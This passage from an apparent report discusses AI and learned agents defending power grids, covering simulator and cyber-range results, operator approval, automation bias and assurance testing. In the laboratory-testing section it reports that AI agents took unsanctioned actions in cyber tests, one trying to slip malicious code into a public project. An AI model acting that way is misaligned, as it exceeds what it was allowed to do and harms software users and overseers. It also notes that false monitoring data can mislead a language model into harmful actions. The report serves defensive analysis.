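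The agent has to make its early mistakes in a simulator, since a utility could not allow them on a working network. The simulator needs realistic attackers and realistic employees. Without realistic employees, the agent may learn to stop attacks by blocking everyone's work. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent can learn quirks of the simulator, perform very well there, and behave unpredictably on a real network.

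Most agents have a fixed input for each computer, so they need retraining when somebody adds a computer to the network. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, avoided this by describing the network as a graph of connected computers, which let one agent defend segments of different sizes. In their simulator, blocking traffic takes one time step, removing malware three and restoring a computer five, and an agent must finish one action before it starts another. A language model may not need retraining. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites one that, without retraining, matched the strongest learned agent submitted to CAGE 2, an earlier simulated competition.

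Other researchers train software to adjust the grid itself. Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, calculate the most damaging combinations of equipment losses for many grid conditions and train a policy to limit the harm. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) adds machine learning to load shedding, so that the grid disconnects some customers before an attack does serious damage. The study reports an F1 score of 0.92, which does not show how often the software would mistakenly cut off customers on a normal day.

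### People and software in the Crate cyber range

Researchers have tested most learned defenders only in simulators. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained theirs in a simulator and then moved them to Crate, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They built an office network of 37 virtual machines, with no grid equipment, for an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files.

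An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time. In its "Guided" setting it took the fastest route to the payroll server, and in its "Exploratory" setting it moved more widely through the network. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It had no command to reverse either action, so an early mistake could do harm for the rest of the session.

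The researchers compared four automated policies. One did nothing, and another followed a rule, responding whenever an alert appeared to show an attack on a machine. The other two were learned agents, one trained on perfect alerts and the other on alerts with 1 per cent false positives and 1 per cent false negatives. Five people with experience of log analysis also defended the network, three against the Guided attacker and two against the Exploratory one. They used a standard security dashboard and a web form that offered the same two actions.

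Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, a compromised machine added its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the total penalty, and a machine that was switched off added its availability rating. Blocking a machine's traffic added half as much as switching it off. The table shows the average total penalties with simulated employees present, and lower is better.

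| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: response | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: response | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Rule-based agent | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent, perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, imperfect alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
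| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The people did best because they responded to far fewer false alarms, even though the Guided attacker did more damage against them than against any of the agents. Switching off one machine with an availability rating of 5 for the whole two hours would carry a penalty of about 1,200, at one step every 30 seconds. The total penalty for the people's responses was smaller than that, while the penalty for the agent trained on perfect alerts was equivalent to switching off about ten such machines.

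The agents also had poorer information than the people. Software translated the security system's alerts into 11 types of attack step for the agents. The researchers designed it to miss as little as possible, so it included many harmless events. With employees present, the average false alarm probability was 3.3 per cent for each type of attack step at each time step, compared with 1 per cent in the better agent's training. The people could read the original alerts on the dashboard and probably recognised many as routine work.

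The penalties left little room for mistakes. An employee's computer carried a penalty of 7 per step if the attacker took it and 5 if the defender switched it off. By the rule above, switching it off to save that machine alone would require about 71 per cent confidence, though it might also protect others. This helps explain why, against the Guided attacker, doing nothing resulted in a penalty about as low as the people's and half the best agent's. That agent would have done better than no defence only if the penalty for each compromise had been about 3.4 times as large. Against the Exploratory attacker, who took many more machines, it did better than no defence even with the original penalties.

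Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has potential but is still far from practical use. Only the agent trained on imperfect alerts beat the simple rules. The one trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rules against both attackers, with and without employees. The study included 134 sessions, about 30 for each automated policy, but five people are too few to measure human performance precisely. The researchers also mistakenly left the attacker's entry point unmonitored, so no defender could remove the attacker completely.

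Some mishaps during the experiments would matter in a control centre too. The first version of the blocking command also cut the affected machine's link to the security system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. At first, the simulated employees switched their computers back on after the defender had switched them off. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the software treated them as completed. A faulty attack tool also made the defenders seem to be doing well for a while, which the researchers noticed only when they compared the results with those from doing nothing.

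### DARPA's mock grid on Plum Island

The American military research agency DARPA tested defensive tools on real grid equipment from 2017 to 2020. Its Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme focused on recovery. DARPA (2015) wanted automated systems that would help engineers restore power within seven days of an attack too large for utilities to handle alone.

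DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the test site, a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off New York, with miniature substations joined by power lines. In seven exercises, teams had to perform a black start, restarting a dead grid without outside power. They used a generator to energise one substation after another while a team of hackers attacked.

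CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports on the November 2018 exercise. The programme had received an initial $77 million by then. The attackers had compromised some of the grid's 40 or 50 breakers, and a data-wiping attack forced the defenders to rebuild much of their network configuration. One tool used data from across the grid to model normal activity and detect anomalies. Researchers sometimes mistook normal grid activity for an attack. In other cases, remote sensors gave them reliable readings of the power flow, which restored their confidence in the system.

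A sensor from a related DARPA programme detected abnormal software on a controller from the faint radio signals it emits. This is useful because malware that falsifies a controller's reports would still have to run on its processor. At its first exercise, the sensor was not rugged or accurate enough for real-time use, but by the last, in October 2020, it was sending alerts to the teams. In that exercise, staff from utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, rather than the researchers who had built them.

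DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid, but its account gives no detection or false alarm rates. The programme is good evidence that automated tools can help people recover a grid under attack, but much weaker evidence for letting software choose the response, because people were in charge. The US Department of Energy has since developed the exercise into Liberty Eclipse, a training programme for utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

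### The case for acting without approval

The argument for letting software respond without a person's approval has four premises:

1. Attacks happen too fast for people to respond.
2. Software recognises attacks reliably.
3. Acting does less harm than waiting.
4. Attackers cannot exploit the response.

All four have to be true of the same response to the same kind of attack.

The final stage of an attack can be too fast for people to respond to. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023) simulated an attack like the one on Kyiv in 2016. The attackers sent a command to every targeted breaker within 12 seconds and disconnected more than 1.6 megawatts of demand. That may also be too fast for a detector, since the detector in the earlier example of 30 breaker commands needed 25 seconds to recognise the pattern.

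Preparing an attack usually takes much longer than carrying it out. The attackers in Ukraine had apparently collected passwords in advance, and the large Polish heat and power plant was warned of password theft months before the wiper ran, though the warning may have concerned a different intruder. In that time, a person could have investigated and changed the passwords. AI may shorten this period. In the British test on a simulated company network, the better model needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over. That would still leave time for human decisions, but only if somebody is on duty.

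How reliably software recognises an attack depends on the evidence it uses. The Crate agents and the researchers on Plum Island both mistook ordinary activity for attacks. Even experts disagree about what counts as suspicious. The eight utilities that FERC and NERC interviewed had no common definition and reacted differently to similar events. The strongest real example in favour of automatic response is the Polish plant, where the software stopped the wiper without waiting for anyone. It relied on a narrow but unmistakable sign, changes to decoy files that no legitimate program had a reason to alter.

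It also supports the claim that acting does less harm than waiting, since the software blocked one destructive program and left the plant running. The Crate results show the opposite when agents respond more broadly to weaker evidence. Against the Guided attacker, every agent did worse than no defence. Kekatos and colleagues propose a compromise for grids, in which software would carry out low-risk responses automatically. High-impact responses, such as disconnecting customers, would first have to pass a simulation, and an operator would then have to confirm them. Staff would need to review the list of low-risk responses regularly, because isolating a workstation is harmless only while another one is available.

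The claim that attackers cannot exploit the response is the hardest to defend. An attacker who knows what triggers a response can trigger it deliberately, and then C, the cost of a mistake, becomes the damage the attacker intends. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) warns that false monitoring data can mislead a language model that runs IT operations. In operational technology, the resulting action might trip a relay or stop a controller. There appears to be no documented case of an attacker causing a grid outage this way. However, a defence can cause an outage by responding as designed to misleading conditions, as the relay that started the 2003 cascade did.

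The same paper proposes letting the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. Other software turns each choice into a prepared command and checks every detail before sending it. This prevents the model from inventing a dangerous command, but an attacker could still trick it into using a permitted one on the wrong machine. Limiting the number of responses reduces that danger. Suppose a control room has six workstations, and the software isolates any that appears compromised. An attacker who can make all six look suspicious could leave the operators with none. If the software may isolate only one before a person reviews the situation, the operators keep five. However, an intruder who really controls two workstations then keeps one until that review.

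## What an operator's approval can and cannot do

Most designs for AI in control rooms leave some decisions to a person. eGridGPT's developers leave the final choice to the operator, the Greek assistant needs approval before it simulates an outage, and where automatic isolations are limited, whoever is on shift decides on any beyond the limit. How much safety this adds depends on when the person decides and what they can find out first.

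### Before, during or after the action

A utility can have people approve each action beforehand, supervise the software and stop it if necessary, or review its actions afterwards. These arrangements correspond roughly to levels 5, 6 and 7 of the automation scale described earlier. Supervised software goes ahead if nobody responds, so a supervisor who is too busy to respond has in effect approved the action. Staff who review actions afterwards may not read the record until the next morning.

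Requiring approval beforehand can prevent mistakes, but it also delays correct actions. A supervisor can stop only what they notice in time. A review afterwards comes too late to stop an action, so it suits actions that staff can easily undo. Its main use is to correct the software before it repeats a mistake. Reviewers also need automatic logs, because people do not reliably remember what they checked. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly computerised "glass-cockpit" aircraft, the pilots' accounts of their decisions tended to include cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

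### The argument for approval

The argument for requiring approval is that a competent person will stop the AI's mistakes. This works if the operator has time to check the proposal, information that does not come from the AI, the skill to judge the proposal, and the authority and willingness to refuse it. If any of these is missing, the approval may be a formality.

The argument also depends on refusal being safe, which is usually true when an assistant proposes to open a breaker while the grid is operating normally. But when software proposes to block an intruder, refusing or hesitating lets the intruder continue, so an operator can cause an outage by refusing as well as by approving.

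### Five minutes and a telephone call

Grid operators have little time for such checks. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid*, a 2016 conference paper based on interviews with control-room dispatchers and observation of their work, found that the dispatchers had no time to look for signs of a cyberattack during their initial response to an incident. Detecting an attack involved people in several roles, at both local and regional levels.

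Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tried to build this limit into a competition for AI agents that relieve overloaded lines. An agent could warn a simulated operator when it had little confidence in its own actions. If a blackout followed, the agent's score for the warning was

100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25),

where m is the number of minutes between the warning and the blackout. A warning 35 minutes ahead scored 100 and one 20 minutes ahead scored 40. Warnings in the last ten minutes earned nothing, because the organisers considered that too late for a person to study the problem. Each warning also used up one unit of the operator's attention, which recovered at 1.5 units a day and could never exceed three. The organisers chose these numbers themselves and no human operator took part, but their allowance of one or two interruptions a day is far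 below the 1,000 false alarms a day in the earlier base-rate example.

Suppose that at 14:00 software finds a script on an engineer's workstation that will start opening breakers at 14:05, and proposes blocking the workstation's commands. The operator reads the alert in 20 seconds and can then phone the engineer to ask whether the script is hers. The call is quicker than a grid study, but it takes four minutes because someone has to find her first. Deciding takes another 10 seconds. At 14:02 a second alert arrives about another workstation, where a script will run at 14:07.

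| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | First alert |
| 14:00:20 | The operator starts the first call |
| 14:02:00 | Second alert |
| 14:04:30 | The operator approves or refuses the first block |
| 14:05:00 | The first script would open breakers |
| 14:07:00 | The second script would open breakers |
| 14:09:00 | Earliest time for a checked decision on the second block |

The operator has five minutes to respond to each alert, and checking it takes four and a half. With a single alert, the operator finishes with 30 seconds to spare, and the approval means that someone has asked the engineer. One operator cannot check a second alert in time if it arrives less than four minutes after the first. If it arrives two minutes after the first, for example, the second check ends two minutes too late.

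If the operator approves the second block anyway, the two approvals look identical in the log, but the second is only as reliable as the detector. If 15 per cent of such alerts are real, as in the earlier example of an unfamiliar login before a breaker opening, 85 of every 100 unchecked approvals would block a legitimate user. Approving could still be right, because 15 per cent is well above the 5 per cent threshold calculated earlier for isolating a workstation. However, software could apply that threshold without waiting for the operator.

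The first call may also help the operator judge the second alert. If the engineer has never heard of the script, an intruder is probably at work and the second alert is more likely to be genuine. But an attacker who knows the procedure could set off a harmless alert first to keep the operator on the phone.

### Information that does not come from the AI

A call to an engineer is useful because the engineer's answer does not depend on the software. An approval window often shows only the AI's summary, its proposed action and readings from the same SCADA system that the AI used. If those readings are false, the operator and the AI will both be wrong.

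*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes monitoring a computer's decisions in an industrial plant as "an impossible task". A computer that follows fully specified rules can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, so the person monitoring it cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the human's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

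Checking everything can also cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work.

Operators may also know less about the grid when software is running it, which researchers call being out of the loop. People who control a plant by hand constantly update a mental picture of its condition and of what they plan to do next. According to Bainbridge, such operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. A person who has been watching automation and suddenly has to decide within five minutes starts without that picture. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect operations.

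Telling operators to watch more carefully will not keep them attentive. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

### Following wrong advice

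Operators may follow the AI even when they have accurate, independent information that contradicts it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not report it, or a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the software.

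Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

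| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at a gauge or the map. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

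The group with the aid did better overall, though Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the results should raise concern about modern cockpits. That group gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the other 12. The aid would have done more harm than good if each of those 12 events had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one. Such events might matter far more during an attack, because the attacker has a reason to make the software fail where failure would do the most damage.

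A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several ways to reduce these errors. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told in training that they must verify. None of these measures made a significant difference. Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

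### Experts doing their own work

The students had nothing at stake and little experience of the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people using AI to analyse data and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts tasks unlike their own jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work, which included all four that found no bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier experiments came from participants who had no reason to check.

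This is grounds for some optimism about grid operators, who have a large stake in the outcome and tend to distrust new tools, but it isn't conclusive. The survey covers tasks such as diagnosis and document review, most of which allow more time than an attack on a grid, and only 12 of its 41 papers recruited the system's intended expert users. Skitka also mentions a companion simulation at NASA in which two-pilot crews still made these errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and reports that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

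*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. It also describes a way to measure the bias more precisely, by counting how often people give a correct answer, then switch to the software's wrong one. A utility could do the same in a simulator by asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

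### Losing the skill to judge

An operator who learned the job by running a grid manually can often tell when a proposal looks wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation gradually erodes this ability. Manual skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the plant oscillate around its target. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they never fully acquire it without practice and feedback. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would lack their skills.

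Some recent evidence points to a similar effect with AI. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better in those sessions than students who had never used it, but 17 per cent worse in maths exams taken without it. This shows that AI can interfere with learning a skill, but not how quickly an experienced operator would lose one. A maths exam is also very different from a control-room shift.

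Operators who know about AI still need to know the grid. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task. People's background in AI had no detectable effect on how likely they were to show automation bias.

Operators' loss of skill may go unnoticed for years, because an operator who approves correct proposals without understanding them looks as competent as one who understands them. The loss becomes apparent when the AI fails or the utility has to disconnect it during an attack. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, crews could restore power by hand because the companies still had people who knew how.

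### Being willing to refuse

A utility can use a written procedure to give operators the authority to refuse requests, but it is harder to ensure that they are willing to refuse. One obstacle is habitual approval, which means agreeing to a request without examining it because earlier requests were nearly always fine. Suppose 99 of every 100 requests are correct and each takes four minutes to check by phone. An operator who checked all 100 would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes to catch one mistake, while a colleague who approved everything unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. Unless the mistake is serious, the time saved outweighs the harm, and managers who track response times may even reward the habit.

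People can also refuse approval too readily. Qadir and Mumtaz describe algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in software faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

An attacker might exploit this by making a defence untrustworthy. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) put 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots in a flight simulator and attacked three of the aircraft's safety-related systems. The attacks led pilots to abandon landings, make unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres and divert to other airports. In 38 per cent of cases, the pilots switched off the attacked system. Switching a system off can be a reasonable response to repeated false warnings, but it leaves the aircraft without that protection if a real danger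 follows. Operators who have spent an hour rejecting an AI's false alarms could similarly reject a real one.

Accountability might help, but it may be hard to impose from outside. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, and this had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only by looking through the results afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

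### How few studies involve grid operators

No published experiment appears to have required a group of working grid operators to approve or refuse an AI's responses during a simulated cyberattack. The closest study of an AI adviser, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), had one participant. It tested ACAT, an early tool from PNNL that uses a neural network to recommend responses to contingencies. The researchers recorded how long the participant took, how much the participant changed the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits. They measured trust with a questionnaire and mental workload through variations in the participant's heartbeat.

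The study was meant to try out a method, and one participant can be enough for that. But one participant cannot show how often operators would accept bad advice. Wenskovitch and colleagues also explain that performance is hard to score because there are usually several acceptable ways to prepare for a contingency. An experiment on automation bias would therefore need some recommendations that experts agree are wrong.

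Nuclear security research has a similar gap. Lee and Seong (2019) wrote that it had concentrated on technology and had not considered that a cyberattack might lead operators to take wrong actions. Nuclear researchers have since tried falsifying control-room displays in simulators, though at least one of these studies included only two licensed operators.

Even a modest experiment with grid operators would add a lot, but it could not establish a low error rate. If 20 operators each reviewed one wrong proposal and all rejected it, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15 per cent, by the 3/n rule used earlier for false alarms.

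### Independent displays and explanations

Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the most important readings directly to the control room and use computer displays for the detail. In a modern grid, the equivalent might be a few phasor measurements that reach the operator through separate equipment. This would have helped FirstEnergy in 2003, when its wall charts relied on the same failed servers as its screens. But Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had gauges they knew to be perfectly accurate, so a separate display is useful only if the procedure requires the operator to check it.

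Operators could form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before they have a hypothesis, and that those who form their own first tend to use the AI more appropriately and decide more accurately. This takes time, so it suits a disputed diagnosis better than a decision due in five minutes.

Some studies in the survey found that explaining how a system worked helped people understand it and avoid trusting it too much, while others found that it only added work. In the telephone example, an explanation that takes a minute to read would use up the 30 spare seconds. It would also come from the same software and data as the alert, so it could not replace the call. A short statement of what would prove the alert wrong, such as "the engineer confirms that the script is hers", might help more, though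 nobody seems to have tested this with grid operators.

### Authorising reversible actions in advance

A utility can also decide before an attack which actions software may take without an operator's approval. Suppose it lets software hold all commands from a suspect workstation, as suggested earlier, but for ten minutes instead of two. In the example, the first hold would last until 14:10 and the second until 14:12. The operator would finish both checks by 14:09 and could then release or extend each hold. The operator could not check a third alert at 14:03 in time, because its hold would end at 14:13, 30 seconds before the check was finished.

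The limits on isolating workstations apply here too. Another one must be available, and the software may hold only a few at once. The operator would also need a quick way to release a hold that is blocking a genuine command.

Bainbridge supports the general principle. She considered a reliable automatic response essential for failures that develop within seconds, and thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The blocked wiper at the Polish heat and power plant remains the best practical evidence. No experiment has shown how well grid operators manage a series of temporary holds, and operators might come to extend the holds as automatically as they would have approved the original requests.

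### Drills and staffing

Regular practice without the AI is the most direct remedy for skill loss. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions fall short. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

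PNNL has developed simulator training that gives grid operators faulty readings, according to Spokane Journal of Business' *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts*. It is meant to teach them to recognise bad information, whether from a broken instrument or an attacker. Of the pilots Smith and colleagues tested, 93 per cent thought training for such attacks could be valuable. That shows that professionals would welcome the training, but not that it improves their decisions.

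Drills should include cases where the AI makes wrong proposals as well as cases where it is unavailable. A utility could measure how many wrong proposals operators approve, but it should do this in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that deliberately adding computer failures to live work to keep people alert would make them distrust the system. Training alone is unlikely to be enough. Alberdi (2009) argues that organisations favour training and new procedures when they respond to apparent over-reliance, although these do not address all of its causes.

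Adding a second person helps only if that person does something different. In Skitka's experiment, both members of each pair watched the same screen, and the second also did multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as people working alone. In the telephone example, a second operator or a member of the security team could call about the second workstation at once and finish by 14:06:30, half a minute before the script runs. If a utility has only one person on duty at night, it has to assume that nobody will check the second alert.

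## Testing and assurance before and after deployment

When one operator is on duty and two alerts arrive together, the utility depends on its software to be right, or at least to do little harm when it is wrong. The utility needs evidence of this before it gives the software any authority. Tests can show a good deal about how one version of an AI defender performs one task at one control centre, but they can't show that it is trustworthy in general.

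### Accuracy, robustness, security and safety

An AI that may isolate an operator's workstation when it finds signs of an intruder is accurate if it is usually right about cases like those it will meet in use. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) defines robustness as maintaining performance when something disturbs the inputs, accidentally or deliberately, and resilience as recovering quickly after performance has dropped. CISA and its partners use "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and computers, and "safety" only for the physical safety of people and property.

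An AI can be accurate, robust, secure or safe and still lack one of the other qualities, so a supplier's accuracy figure covers a small part of what a utility needs to know. An AI that identifies 99 per cent of the compromised workstations in last year's records is accurate, but it is not robust if it flags every workstation when one source of logs fails. A robust AI might cope with missing logs but have a default password that an intruder could use to log in and isolate any workstation. An AI that nobody can tamper with is still unsafe if it may isolate the only workstation from which operators can switch off a line that has fallen across a road. An AI that misses half of all intrusions may be safe if it can only isolate a spare workstation for ten minutes.

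### An assurance case for isolating one workstation

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system in a stated use, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The argument matters because good evidence may support a different claim. For instance, a high detection rate is not evidence that operators can manage without a particular workstation.

Suppose a control room has six workstations. The utility's claim is that version 3 of the AI may isolate one of them for up to ten minutes without approval, because this would do less harm than waiting for whoever is on duty. The case might rest on six supporting claims:

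| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot isolate a second workstation | Tests of a separate program that counts isolations and rejects a second | The AI's account can also change firewall rules, which bypasses the program |
| Operators can run the grid without any one workstation | Drills that remove each of the six in turn during a busy shift | One workstation has a function that the drills did not use |
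| Operators can end an isolation at once | Timed drills | The isolation also cuts off the release button |
| Mistaken isolations are rare enough | Months of running the AI on live data without authority | Work patterns change afterwards |
| Isolation hinders a real intruder | Staged attacks on a copy of the network | The intruder also controls a server |
| The evidence applies to the software in use | A digital fingerprint of the tested version | The supplier updates the model remotely |

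If the first three claims hold, the operators lose one workstation for at most ten minutes when the AI isolates it by mistake. The AI then only has to be right often enough to justify that small loss. Engineers can test these three claims much as they would test a remedial action scheme, because the claims do not depend on the AI's judgement. Writing out the case also reveals gaps, such as the need for the counting program to limit repeated isolations as well as simultaneous ones. Otherwise, the AI could isolate workstations one after another.

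### From recorded data to limited authority

CISA advises utilities to begin on test equipment, where quick, rough tests allow many rounds of correction, then test on more realistic equipment that is not in service, and finally on the working system. For the workstation AI, this process could have six stages.

Testing on recorded data means replaying last year's logins, network traffic and commands to the AI. This costs little, and the utility can repeat the test exactly to compare two versions of the AI. It also shows how often the AI would have flagged ordinary work. However, the recorded events don't change in response to the AI's actions. If the AI isolates a workstation at 02:25, the recording still shows that workstation opening a breaker at 02:26, so the test can't show whether the isolation would have worked.

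A simulation reacts to the defender's actions and can include thousands of attacks that never happened at the utility. But it cannot reveal effects that its designers left out, such as the side effects of the blocking command in the Swedish experiment.

A digital twin adds the present layout and loads of the utility's own grid. It might show that losing one of six workstations is harmless at three in the morning but not during a storm, when operators need them all. To show this, the twin has to include the control centre's computers as well as the lines and substations, because power flows do not change when a workstation goes offline. A twin also inherits any errors in the data it receives.

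Testing on real hardware in a laboratory reveals delays, firmware faults, and devices that respond to commands in unexpected ways. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can handle up to 138 kilovolts and runs a voluntary programme for testing AI on grids, according to *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025). At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. A laboratory can test only a few situations, and its equipment will differ from any one utility's. A laboratory that tests AI agents also needs strong isolation. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* cites an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project.

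In silent running, the AI receives live data alongside the operators and records what it would have done, but cannot act. Staff should judge each event before they see the AI's decision. This is the best test of how often the AI would interrupt real work. Suppose that in six months it would have isolated 12 workstations, all of which staff find were in legitimate use. With real authority, it would make about 24 such mistakes a year, causing 24 units of harm on the scale used earlier, where a correct isolation prevents 20. The AI would then be worth using only if the utility expected at least 1.2 intrusions a year that isolation would stop. Attacks rarely occur during silent running, and the test cannot show how an isolation would affect people's work.

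Limited authority might mean letting the AI isolate a single workstation for ten minutes, on shifts with an extra person. The utility learns only at this stage whether operators release mistaken isolations promptly or let them expire. The results support only the level of authority tested. For example, a year of isolating single workstations without problems is weak evidence for letting the AI block all commands to a substation.

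### What a clean record proves

The 3/n rule used earlier comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

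In the Greek grid experiment, Mylonas and colleagues saw no rule violations in 1,416 runs, so the failure rate could still be as high as 0.21 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence bound). At 100 actions a day, that rate would mean a failure about every five days.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 a day |
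| 1,416 | 0.21% | 1 every 5 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 every 33 days |
| 109,500 | 0.0027% | 1 a year |

The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but the utility cannot establish that from the trials alone. A single failure in the trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the utility would then need some 173,000 trials to support a limit of one failure a year. Whether it needs a limit that strict depends on how much harm a failure would cause. It may be able to tolerate a mistaken ten-minute isolation every few weeks, but not disconnecting a town by mistake that often.

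Repeated trials of the same task also count for less than they seem to. The 1,416 runs consisted of 118 tasks, each run 12 times. A standard correction for such repeats is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If ρ were 0.5, the 1,416 runs would be worth about 218 independent ones, and the bound would rise to 1.4 per cent. If it were 1, only the 118 tasks would count, and the bound would be 2.5 per cent, or two to three failures a day. The true value of ρ is hard to estimate when nothing has failed.

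### Attackers who look for the failures

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the AI will meet in use. This is reasonable for storms and broken sensors, provided that the tests include enough of them, but not for attacks, because an attacker looks for the program's weak points.

Suppose one situation in 10,000 makes the AI isolate the wrong workstation. A utility that runs 3,000 randomly chosen tests has only a 26 per cent chance of encountering such a situation. An attacker who has bought a copy of the product and can try 100 situations a minute will find one in 100 minutes on average, and can then use it in every attack. The AI's failure rate under attack is therefore close to 100 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent in random testing. More random tests would estimate the 0.01 per cent rate more precisely, but would not measure the rate under attack.

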